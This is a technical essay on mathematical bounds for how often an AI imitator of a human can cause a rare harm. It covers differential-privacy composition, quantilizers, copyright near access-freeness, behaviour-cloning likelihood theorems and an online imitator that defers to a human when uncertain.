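With c = 0.001, no token is more than about 0.1% likelier under the imitator than under the human. Over 10,000 tokens, an output can therefore be at most e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier under the imitator. If the human's probability of causing the harm is one in a billion, the imitator's is at most 0.000022, about 450 times lower than the Hellinger limit. If the human never causes the harm, neither does the imitator. But the factor grows exponentially with length, and for the one-in-a-billion baseline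 the limit reaches 1 at about 20,700 tokens.

An imitator can reach the full factor of 22,000 by leaving out something the human does. Suppose the human stops to check their work with a probability of about 0.001 at each token. The imitator never stops, so every other token is more likely by a factor of e^0.001. The human writes 10,000 tokens without checking in about one episode in 22,000. The imitator does so in every episode, so if the harm is sending an unchecked report, p is 1.

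To exclude this case, the cap must be two-sided, so that the imitator also gives each token at least e^(−c) times the human's probability. It must then check its work nearly as often as the human does. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the imitator makes some tokens likelier, it must make others less likely, and the log ratios largely cancel on average. The expected log ratio per token is at most c(e^c − 1), which is about c², or one in a million here, so the imitator also meets the assumption of κ = 0.000001.

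### Composition theorems from privacy research

How such ratios accumulate is a central question in differential privacy, the study of how to answer questions about a database without exposing anyone in it. A method of answering is differentially private if each answer has nearly the same probability whether or not a particular person's record is in the database. Every answer reveals a little, and composition theorems bound how much many answers reveal together. For imitation, the human and the imitator correspond to the databases with and without the record, and each token corresponds to an answer. The theorems hold even when each question depends on earlier answers, so they apply to tokens that depend on the text before them.

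Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, restate a result by Dwork and colleagues that is now known as advanced composition. Applied to an imitator with a two-sided cap, it says that for any δ between 0 and 1

p ≤ e^g × p_H + δ, where g = Tc(e^c − 1) + c√(2T × ln(1/δ)).

The first term of g is the expected sum of the log ratios, which is 0.01 in the example. The second term covers chance fluctuations around it, which grow with √T, as in a random walk. If δ is one in a billion, the second term is 0.644. So g is about 0.654, and the factor falls from 22,000 to about 1.9.

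In exchange, the bound has an extra failure probability δ, which is needed because some texts are 22,000 times as likely under the imitator. Suppose each token is a choice between two words, and the imitator favours one of them by as much as the cap allows. The imitator is then e^10 times as likely as the human to write the text that has the favoured word in all 10,000 places, but the human's chance of writing it is roughly one in 2^10,000. Advanced composition excludes such texts from the bound and counts their probability in δ. Kairouz and colleagues point out that when δ is zero, nobody can improve on adding up the caps. They also work out exactly how much privacy can degrade when δ is positive, which is somewhat less than this formula allows.

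The failure probability δ must also fit within the harm budget, because the rare texts it covers might be the harmful ones. With a baseline of one in a billion, the limit is 2.9 in a billion, and δ accounts for about a third of it. A δ of one in a million would make up nearly the whole limit. Reducing δ from one in a billion to one in a trillion raises the factor multiplying the baseline only from 1.9 to 2.1.

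Later theorems give tighter bounds when the steps also have a small total variation distance. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the exact result for steps that have both a ratio cap and a total variation cap. A two-sided ratio cap of c = 0.001 alone limits the total variation distance per token to at most 0.0005. If the distance is never more than a hundredth of that, the worst case is a pair of writers who have the same probabilities at a randomly chosen 99% of their tokens and differ as much as the ratio cap allows at the rest. The factor is then roughly 1.1 instead of 1.9. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists further refinements, including a theorem by Murtagh and colleagues for steps with unequal caps. That theorem would suit text, where some tokens are much harder to predict than others.

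All of these theorems need a cap on the ratio that holds for every token after every history. Training on recorded text only lowers an average, which depends little on tokens the human almost never writes. People who want a ratio bound therefore usually build it into the way the system chooses its outputs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system of this kind in a 2016 paper. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to their base probabilities. The quantilizer is meant as a compromise between copying a human and maximising a utility function that may leave out something important.

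The quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor showed that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. She also showed that no other strategy with the same cost limit scores higher on the utility function. The summary warns that quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games"; one reason is that the ratios multiply across rounds.

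Suppose a task has ten steps and the system quantilizes at each one with q = 0.1. The factor over the whole task is then 10^10. The system can reach this factor, for example if the best-ranked action at every step is one that the human takes 10% of the time. The quantilizer would always take all ten of those actions, while the human would do so once in ten billion attempts. If the system instead draws complete ten-step plans from the human distribution and quantilizes once among them, the factor is 10. With a baseline harm probability of one in a billion, quantilizing whole plans limits the probability to one in a hundred million, while quantilizing at each step gives a limit of 10, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

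*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each of a finite number of situations. It shows that the resulting policy, like an ordinary optimal one, can depend only on the current situation. A language model has far too many possible histories for this result to apply directly.

A more practical method, which *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses, is to sample several outputs from a model trained on human behaviour and keep the best. With ten samples, the chosen output can be harmful only if at least one of the ten is, so the probability of harm is at most ten times the model's own. However, the post argues that stronger selection weakens the guarantee as it makes the system more capable, and that ten times the computation gives only a small amount of optimisation. One commenter replied that the aim was to be safer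 than systems that don't start from a human distribution, not to make generative models safer, and worried more that the base distribution itself might be unsafe.

When the base distribution is an imitator instead of the human, the factor of 10 multiplies the imitator's risk. In the running example, the imitator may, in about 1% of episodes, commit a harm that the human never commits. The best of ten samples may then be harmful in almost 10% of episodes, if the harmful outputs also get the highest scores. A ratio bound relative to the imitator can't remove the additive error the imitator acquired in training.

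### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply a ratio bound to a different harm, copying protected works. They compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. The model is k-near access-free if no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, with k in bits. The probability that the model copies the work is then at most 2^k times the probability that the safe model reproduces it by accident.

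One way they describe to enforce the bound is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The final model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If V is the total variation distance between the two models, the final model does anything at most 1/(1 − V) times as often as either of them. For example, V might be 0.01 because each model copies some work from its own half 1% of the time. The model that never saw that work almost never reproduces it, and the final model does so at most about 1.01 times as often. So a modest total variation distance can give a strong ratio bound, provided that at least one of the two models doesn't have the fault. If two imitators both learned the same bad habit, taking the smaller probability would preserve it.

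This is hard to apply to complete texts with neural models, so Vyas and colleagues tested it one token at a time. With models of 350 million parameters, the average k was 0.228 bits per token, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than the original ones. Over 100 tokens, that k comes to a factor of about 7 million. This may be tolerable for copyright, because a safe model's chance of reproducing a particular text shrinks exponentially with the text's length, much faster than the factor grows. At the models' average entropy of about 3.2 bits per token, that chance is around one in 10^97 for 100 tokens. The researchers call this a crude interpretation and say its assumptions won't strictly hold.

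Most other harms don't become rarer in this way as outputs get longer. If p_H stays at one in a billion, a factor that grows by 0.228 bits per token makes the bound vacuous after about 131 tokens.

Another algorithm from Vyas and colleagues checks a complete output at once. It draws the output from a model, rejects it if that model makes it more than 2^k times as likely as at least one of the safe models does, and tries again. If a fraction ν of the outputs pass, the overall factor is at most 2^k/ν, whatever the length, as with quantilizing whole plans. In a test on small images, where copies of two pictures made up about 2% of the training data, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of outputs at a threshold of k = 500 bits, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied either picture. Even a factor of 2^500 would leave copying very unlikely, because the researchers estimate the chance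 of producing a particular picture by accident at roughly one in 2^7,680. The check needs a safe model whose probabilities a computer can calculate, so a human can't serve as the safe model.

They also consider a version that uses the reverse KL divergence instead of the maximum ratio. It gives a similar bound if the log ratio is seldom far from its average, but adds a small failure probability for the cases where it is, much like δ in advanced composition.

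Even a small ratio gives little protection on a prompt where the baseline is high. If a user pastes in a protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this outcome and compare it to pasting the text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical and proves that a model can enable verbatim copying while satisfying the definition. An imitator is similarly vulnerable to requests that would fool the human. If a fraudster could talk the human clerk into a payment half the time, a ratio bound of 2 allows the imitator to pay every time.

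The distances so far ignore how different two outputs are, so consistently writing "color" instead of "colour" is enough to make several of the bounds vacuous. Vyas and colleagues mention earthmover distances as an alternative. These measure how much editing it would take to turn one writer's outputs into the other's, so a change of spelling counts for little. But such a distance gives a harm bound only if small edits can't turn a harmless output into a harmful one. That assumption may often be reasonable for prose, but in a shell command a single stray space can be enough to delete the wrong directory.

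### The distances compared

The table sets both the human baseline and δ to one in a billion, K to 0.01 for both directions of the KL divergence, and c to 0.001. The last column gives the length at which each limit reaches 1 if the per-token figures stay the same.

| Distance | Growth with T | Harm bound for one episode | Limit at 10,000 tokens | Empty from about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
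| Total variation, from Pinsker at each token | Proportional to T | p_H + T√(κ/2) | 7.07 | 1,400 tokens |
| Forward KL, Pinsker applied once | K grows with T, the bound with √T | p_H + √(K/2) | 0.071 | 2 million tokens |
| Forward KL, rare-event form | Proportional to T when p_H is tiny | p_H + √(2p_H K) + 2K | 0.020 | 500,000 tokens |
| Hellinger | D² at most proportional to T | (√p_H + D)² | 0.010 | 1 million tokens |
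| Reverse KL | K grows with T | (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p_H) | 0.034 | 20 million tokens |
| Ratio cap, plain product | Exponential in T | e^(Tc) × p_H | 0.000022 | 20,700 tokens |
| Two-sided ratio cap, advanced composition | Exponent grows with √T at first, later with T | e^g × p_H + δ | 0.0000000029 | 5.5 million tokens |

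## Can learning from whole demonstrations remove the effect of length?

The bounds so far add up a per-token error over the length of the output. Whole demonstrations contain more information than a per-token average. Suppose an imitator is wrong at every token in one episode in 1,000 and perfect in the rest. Its average error ε is 0.001, so for outputs of T = 10,000 tokens the coupling bound Tε is 10, which is vacuous. Yet the imitator departs from the human in only 0.1% of episodes. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that takes advantage of this and, under their conditions, does not depend on T.

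### One likelihood for each demonstration

The learner has a list Π of candidate policies and n complete demonstrations, each T tokens long. It picks the candidate that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This is behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, the usual way to train a language model, because the log of a demonstration's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the human's policy is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ

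D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories, |Π| is the number of candidates, and δ is the chance of an unlucky training set. If the human never commits the harm, p is at most D², so the same limit applies to p. With a billion candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.005, whether the demonstrations have 100 tokens or 100,000.

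The proof is a standard maximum-likelihood argument. It considers one candidate at distance D from the human and, for each demonstration, the square root of the ratio of the candidate's probability to the human's. By the definition of D², this square root averages exactly 1 − D²/2 over the human's demonstrations. The product of the square roots over n independent demonstrations therefore averages (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).

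The learner can choose this candidate over the human's policy only if the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, that happens with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that the learner chooses any of them is at most |Π| × e^(−nD²/2), which equals δ when D² = 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Each demonstration counts as one outcome, however many tokens it has. Anything a user or tool contributes cancels in the ratio.

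The older analysis loses a factor of T because it uses the average error per token. Foster and colleagues note that longer demonstrations do not guarantee a lower average, since the tokens within one demonstration depend on each other. Multiplying the average by T then treats the errors as if they were spread over as many episodes as possible, but the learner would reject a candidate imitator with such errors because they would show up in many demonstrations. Errors concentrated in a few episodes are harder to detect but affect only those episodes.

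### How long is the list of candidates?

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the human's policy is on the list. To remove the effect of length, ln|Π| must also stay the same as outputs get longer. Suppose there are S possible situations and A possible actions. If a policy uses the same rule at every step, there are A^S policies and ln|Π| is S × ln A. If it can use a different rule at each step, ln|Π| is T times as large, so the bound depends on length again. Foster and colleagues expect language models to benefit because they use the same weights at every position.

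This explains most of the apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, in which the learner's extra cost grows as S × T²/n. They allow a different rule at every step, which accounts for one factor of T. The other factor arises because the total cost can be as large as T, so it disappears when the harm is a single event.

Their learner also can't apply what it learns in one situation to another. It copies the human's observed frequencies where it has data and guesses everywhere else. In text, nearly every long history is missing from the demonstrations, so such a learner would soon be guessing all the time. In Foster and colleagues' theorem, each candidate specifies what to do after every possible history, so demonstrations that rule out a candidate also rule out its behaviour in histories nobody demonstrated. The theorem's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption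 that the human is on a short list of candidates.

For neural networks, the list of policies is long. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 billion, and the limit on p would stay above 1 until there were about 22 billion demonstrations. This count is far too pessimistic because many settings behave almost identically. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that counts groups of similar policies instead. The policies in a group must agree more closely as T increases, because small differences in log probability add up. For a class with a fixed, modest number of parameters, the limit then depends on T only through a logarithm.

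Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Coverage Principle* that even this kind of count can grow as a power of T when a model has very many parameters. They also consider such counts conservative for modern networks. So the theorem explains how the effect of length can disappear, but it doesn't give a usable number for a large language model.

### Accumulating costs and variable humans

Foster and colleagues state their results for costs in general. If the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's extra cost is at most 4R × D², where R is the largest total cost an episode can have. For a single harm event, R = 1. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with length, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound grows quadratically.

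When the human's choices vary, the bound gains a term of √(6σ²D²), where σ² is no larger than the variance of the human's own total cost. This term shrinks only as 1/√n, so with costs of up to 1 per step the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that this slow rate is unavoidable in general. For any learner, they construct a problem with three situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which the learner falls short of the human by at least a constant times √(σ²/n), with probability at least 1/8.

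This problem largely doesn't affect rare harms. The variance of an event with probability p_H is p_H(1 − p_H), which is close to zero when the human is careful. If the human never commits the harm, the limit on p falls as 1/n however much their wording varies. In the example with a billion candidates, the limit rises from 0.005 to about 0.029 if the human commits the harm in 1% of episodes.

No method can make the limit fall faster than 1/n in general, even for a human whose behavior never varies. Suppose a certain kind of request arrives, on average, in one of every n episodes. The chance that all n demonstrations miss it is about 37%. If two candidates differ only in how they handle that request, and one of them deletes a database, the demonstrations don't show which candidate matches the human. The learner may pick the one that deletes the database, which makes p equal to 1/n. Longer demonstrations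 would not help, because the request would still be missing. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for a problem with just two situations and two candidates, and it holds even for learners that can question the expert.

### Experiments with walking, shooting and brackets

In their experiments, the expert was a trained neural network. The imitator started with fresh random weights but had the same architecture, so it could represent the expert. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every length.

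The researchers varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that this is because longer episodes contain more data.

The results for language were less favourable. A small transformer had to complete a string of brackets using exactly T more symbols, closing every open bracket in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall grew with T. The paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of length, but its results section reports the increase. The shortfall also grew slightly in a simple driving game.

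Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of the task, because a longer bracket string requires a more complex policy, which makes ln|Π| larger. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew considerably with T for brackets and much less for driving. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The bracket task is probably the better guide to language agents, since a whole program is both longer and harder to write than one function. All of these tests measured average reward, so they provide little evidence about rare harms.

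### When nobody on the list is the human

Training rarely finds the exact best candidate. According to Foster and colleagues, if the imitator's log loss is slightly above the best candidate's, the bound rises by about that difference, with no extra factor of T. However, the difference is summed over the whole demonstration, so a fixed excess loss per token makes the bound grow linearly with length again. For example, an excess of one millionth of a nat per token adds up to 0.01 nats over 10,000 tokens.

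The damage can be much worse if the human's policy isn't on the list at all, a situation known as misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the best candidate may have a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the human, while training with log loss selects one whose squared distance is of the order of ε²T, up to a constant. (Their ε is a distance over the whole trajectory, not an error per token.)

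For example, suppose the list has only two candidates and outputs are 10,000 tokens long. The first behaves exactly like the human except on requests in Welsh, which make up one request in 100,000. On those it writes odd but harmless Welsh, which adds one nat of loss per token. The second writes perfect Welsh but deletes the database in 5% of all episodes. The first candidate's extra loss is 10,000 nats on a Welsh request, or 0.1 nats per episode on average. The second's is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats per episode, so with enough data, training selects the candidate that deletes databases.

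If the outputs were only 1,000 tokens long, the first candidate's average extra loss would be 0.01 nats and training would select it. Length matters here because the loss on a bad episode can grow with every token, but the episode counts at most once towards the probability of harm.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. If the human never makes a token more than W times as likely as a candidate does, the selected policy's squared distance is at most on the order of (T × ln W)/δ times the best candidate's, plus terms that shrink as 1/n. The 1/δ means that a small fraction of training sets can lead to much worse choices. Training on separate portions of the data and then comparing the resulting models removes the factor of 1/δ but leaves the factor of T.

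An alternative called the ρ-estimator avoids the factor of T. It compares the candidates' probabilities for whole demonstrations and caps how much any one demonstration can count. In the Welsh example, a strange reply would count at most 1 instead of 10,000. But the method must search for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical for ordinary models. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can avoid growth with T altogether, even for a simple class of language models.

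They also prove that methods which add up separate losses for each token can't avoid a factor of order T, even with unlimited data. But in the example used to prove this, the best candidate's squared distance is 2^(−T), so even T times that is negligible for a long output, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. The result for log loss is more worrying in practice, because the selected policy can end up far from the human in absolute terms.

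Noise in the expert's feedback can also make the bound depend on length again. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses an algorithm for this setting whose guarantee contains the term T × ln|Π|/n. Under an additional condition, a different procedure removes the T but replaces the factor ln|Π| with |Π|. For a billion candidates, that factor rises from about 21 to a billion.

### Why good coverage is not a harm bound

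The theorem uses Hellinger distance because the KL divergence of a learned imitator can grow with length even when the human's policy is on the list. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter class of models for which the forward KL divergence over a whole output is at least T/(4n) in at least a quarter of training runs, however the learner chooses a model from the class. For 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each, this lower bound is 0.25 nats.

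They trace the problem to what they call missing mass, the kinds of output that are too rare to appear in the demonstrations and that the learner may get badly wrong. These outputs may make up only about 1/n of what the human writes, but the log ratio on each can be as large as T, which gives an average of about T/n. Hellinger distance counts a badly wrong output once, however long it is.

Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, coverage. Coverage fails on an output if the imitator is at least r times less likely than the human to produce it. They bound how often this happens for outputs the human writes. The bound does not explicitly depend on T, and it improves as r grows. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to length, while the rate of coverage failures did not change.

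Coverage predicts whether someone who draws many samples and keeps the best will find a good answer. It gives almost no protection against harm, because it requires the imitator to produce the human's behavior often enough but hardly limits what else the imitator does. For example, an imitator might behave like the human in a fifth of its episodes and do something terrible in the rest. Everything the human writes is only five times less likely under this imitator, so its coverage at r = 8 is perfect, even though p is 0.8.

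The theorems for log loss assume that training finds the best-fitting candidate. Chen and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each batch of data, can produce a model whose coverage error is proportional to T even when the best-fitting candidate's is not. Rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes the dependence on T in the class of models they study.

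### Steering angles and other continuous actions

For continuous actions, the theorem is usually as uninformative as the coupling bound, for the same reason. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss cannot be used to imitate a deterministic expert in this setting, and studies the effect of rounding the actions to a finite list.

The exponential growth in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* occurs even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to tell which system is the real one. A controller that did nothing would be stable in both but would imitate poorly. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates well therefore risks making one of the systems unstable.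 If deviations then grow by 1% per step, they are about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

In a simulation of a system like this, random steering eventually stayed closer to the right course than any learned controller did. But these are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. The first is to carry out a short sequence of actions before looking at the situation again. If the system settles down without any control, this prevents the imitator's reactions from amplifying its own errors. The total squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most a constant times the imitator's error on the demonstrations, regardless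 of T. The sequences can be quite short, but the robot can't react to anything unexpected while carrying one out.

For systems that don't settle down by themselves, no learning method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case if it sees only ordinary demonstrations. The second remedy is to disturb the expert's actions at random in only some of the demonstrations and record the expert's intended actions, so that the data show how the expert recovers. In simulated running tasks, this worked about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly, or better.

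A bound on deviation can also bound harm. If the expert never crashes, and the imitator can crash only by straying at least half a metre from the expert's path, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a crash is at most four times the expected total squared deviation, measured in square metres.

### Outputs longer than the demonstrations

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem for log loss covers only episodes like the demonstrated ones. The requests must come from the same source, and T is the length of both the demonstrations and the imitator's outputs. If the demonstrations have 1,000 tokens and the imitator writes 100,000, the theorem covers only the first 1,000. A candidate that copies the human perfectly up to that point and then does something else would fit the demonstrations as well as the human's own policy.

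An engineer could divide the long task into 100 segments of 1,000 tokens and start each one afresh from a short summary. If every segment began in a situation like those at the start of the demonstrations, the theorem would apply to each. But the limits would add up, so a limit of 0.005 per segment would give a limit of about 0.5 for the whole task.

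## Can an imitator that keeps asking the human hold its total error down?

An imitator that keeps learning from the human while it works might retain its guarantee on outputs longer than the demonstrations. A program that only predicts what the human will write next can have a finite total error over an endless text, which is an encouraging precedent.

### A finite budget of errors for a program that only predicts

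The program starts with a list of candidate models of the human. Each has a prior weight, the probability the program gives it before seeing any text, and the weights add up to 1. After every token the human writes, the program raises the weights of the candidates that expected it and lowers the others. Its next prediction is the weighted average of theirs. If the true human policy is on the list with prior weight w, then

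κ₁ + κ₂ + κ₃ + … ≤ ln(1/w),

where κ₁ is the expected forward KL divergence of the first prediction, κ₂ that of the second, and so on without end. Ray Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind, and Hutter later extended it.

The program's probability for a whole text is a weighted average over all the candidates, and the true one contributes w times the human's probability. The human is therefore at most 1/w times as likely as the program to write any given text, so the log of that ratio is at most ln(1/w). By the chain rule, the sum of the divergences is the average of this log ratio, so it is also at most ln(1/w).

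If w is one in a billion, the budget is 20.7 nats, so the expected number of predictions with a divergence above 0.01 nats is at most about 2,070, however long the program runs. The budget may be much larger for a realistic human. If the prior weight halves with each additional bit of a candidate's length, a human policy that takes a billion bits to write down has a budget of about 690 million nats. This budget still doesn't grow with the length of the text.

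The result assumes that the human writes every token and the program sees it. If the program instead writes the text itself, by sampling from its own predictions, and treats that text as evidence about the human, this is mathematically the same as picking one candidate at random, according to the prior weights, and copying it forever. With w = 0.1, the program copies a wrong candidate in 90% of runs. Its total forward divergence is still at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but the bound p ≤ 1 − e^(−K) then allows a harm probability of up to 0.9.

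The program could instead ignore its own tokens when it updates the weights, but then it learns nothing while it acts. A clerk program that wrongly predicts the human would approve a fraudulent transfer will approve it without learning that the human would have refused.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) describes an imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. It has a single run that never restarts, whereas DAgger consults the human during training and over many fresh starts. One of the paper's examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart a relationship after spoiling it.

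The imitator assigns each candidate a weight, as the predictor does, but updates the weights only on actions that the human chose. At each step it ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set by the designers. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human to choose with the leftover probability, θ.

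Suppose three candidate models of the payments clerk have current weights of 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005, and α is 0.01. The imitator drops the third. On the next request, the first candidate would approve with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.10. The imitator approves with probability 0.02, refuses with probability 0.90, and asks the clerk with probability 0.08.

If the first candidate is the true one, the imitator and the clerk together approve 2.16% of such requests, which is 1.08 times the clerk's own 2%. If the second is true, they approve 2.8%, far below the clerk's own 10%. In general, as long as the true human policy is among the candidates the imitator keeps, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the human. This ratio bound tightens as the imitator needs to ask less often.

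An action that the human would never take stays impossible, because the true candidate gives it probability zero. For a harm that the human never commits, the only danger is that the imitator drops the true candidate. The paper's Theorem 2 limits this danger:

the true candidate stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

A candidate can drop out only if its current weight is below α. The reciprocal of the true candidate's weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. For a harm that the human never commits, p is therefore at most α/w, however long the imitator runs.

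### The price in questions

A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but it also leaves more candidates that can disagree, so the imitator asks more often. Theorem 1 limits the asking:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of possible actions. The cube arises because the proof first limits the squared disagreement among the candidates on the human's actions, and the imitator sees those actions only a fraction θ of the time. The theorem allows the questions to go on forever. If θ falls as 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the imitator still asks about 2√t questions in the first t steps.

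The theorem implies that, on average, the imitator asks the human in at most a fraction (s/t)^(1/3) of the first t steps. The table shows this bound for two possible actions and w = 0.1, a generous starting weight for the truth.

| Chance of dropping the truth, α/w | α | s | Steps before the limit on asking falls to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^17 |
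| One in a billion | 10^(−10) | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^35 |

Even in the first row, the theorem's bound allows the imitator to ask a question at every step for about the first 500 million steps. Cutting the chance of dropping the truth by a factor of ten multiplies s by a thousand.

The dependence on w is also steep. Because α has to be well below w, s grows roughly as 1/w⁴, whereas the predictor's budget grows only as ln(1/w). Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and say they may have missed a better result. They suggest letting the imitator watch the human for a while first, so that the truth's weight is much larger when the run starts. That weight nearly doubles at each step if half of the rival candidates predict the wrong action, but it rises very slowly if the rivals err one at a time.

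For comparison, they also describe results for tasks that restart. With episodes of T steps and a target error rate of 0.01, the imitator in Syed and Schapire's analysis needs on the order of T³/0.01 labelled actions. Judah and colleagues reduced this to the order of T × ln(T³/0.01) by letting the imitator choose when to ask. For T = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, this cuts the number of labels from 100 billion to about 25,000. Both analyses assume that the human is close to deterministic, and neither covers a run in which a mistake is permanent.

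### Testing the guarantee with numbers

Theorem 4 covers the whole record of the run. Given that the true candidate stays in the set, the reverse KL divergence over t steps is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Making the run a thousand times longer raises this limit only about a hundredfold, so the average divergence per step falls towards zero. But the limit doesn't keep the total below a fixed value, and it is very large even for short runs. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it is about 98,000 nats at 1,000 steps. The reverse-KL formula turns that into a useful limit on harm only when p_H is below about e^(−98,000).

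Theorem 5 deals with rare events directly. If p now stands for the probability that the harm occurs and the true candidate stays in the set, then

p ≤ t²s/(ln(t²s/(27p_H)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p_H^(1/3))))³.

For a fixed run length, the right side falls to zero as p_H does, roughly as 1/(ln(1/p_H))³. An inequality from the proof is easier to read:

p ≤ p_H × exp((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

Setting p = 1 shows where the bound becomes vacuous. With s = 5 × 10^8 and t = 1,000, the exponent is about 80,000, so the bound rules out nothing unless the human's probability of the event, p_H, is below roughly e^(−80,000). To bring the limit down to 1%, p_H would have to be about e^(−370,000). For comparison, the chance of guessing 1,000 coin tosses in a row is about e^(−693). Theorem 5 also leaves out the runs in which the imitator drops the true model, so the full bound on harm is 0.1 higher.

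The theorem gives such a weak limit at this length because it relies on Theorem 1, which doesn't yet limit the number of questions. A cruder argument gives a tighter limit. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so p is at most 2^t × p_H over t steps. At 1,000 steps, this limit is useful when p_H is below e^(−693). With these values of w and α, it stays tighter than the theorem's limit until about 1.5 billion steps.

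Both limits hold for events of any kind, including harms built up from many actions that are each harmless. But many harms are single actions, such as deleting a database. Suppose the human's chance of taking such an action is at most q at every step, whatever has happened before. The imitator's chance is then at most 2q per step while the truth stays in the set, so p is at most 2tq. If q is one in a billion, p is at most two in a million after 1,000 steps, plus α/w for the runs in which the truth drops out. For harms of this kind, the guarantee is limited mainly by α/w, and making α/w smaller requires asking the human more questions.

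Cohen and colleagues begin their list of weaknesses with the assumptions. Besides realizability, the designers need a good value for α. This requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how to get one. If the imitator's candidate models don't include the true model of the human, but the best approximation to it rarely causes a bad event, they think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause it either, though they don't prove this.

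### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a toy problem in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible employees. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who insists on a Michelin star therefore quits after a single recommendation that lacks it.

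The researchers set α to 10^(−14) and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. Nobody wanted a restaurant in about five steps out of eight. The imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run, with a spread of about 53, which is about one question for every 25 recommendations. No client ever quit.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the candidates the imitator still kept assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to a particular recommendation for the second client. The imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11, and added the probability it withheld to its chance of asking the human.

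If all the candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50 in this problem, so Theorem 1 would have allowed a question at every step of every run. The imitator did well even though the bound was uninformative. The experiment is modest evidence of safety, because seeing no departures among 60 clients is compatible with a departure rate of up to about 5%, and the experiment was set up so that the true employee was on the list.

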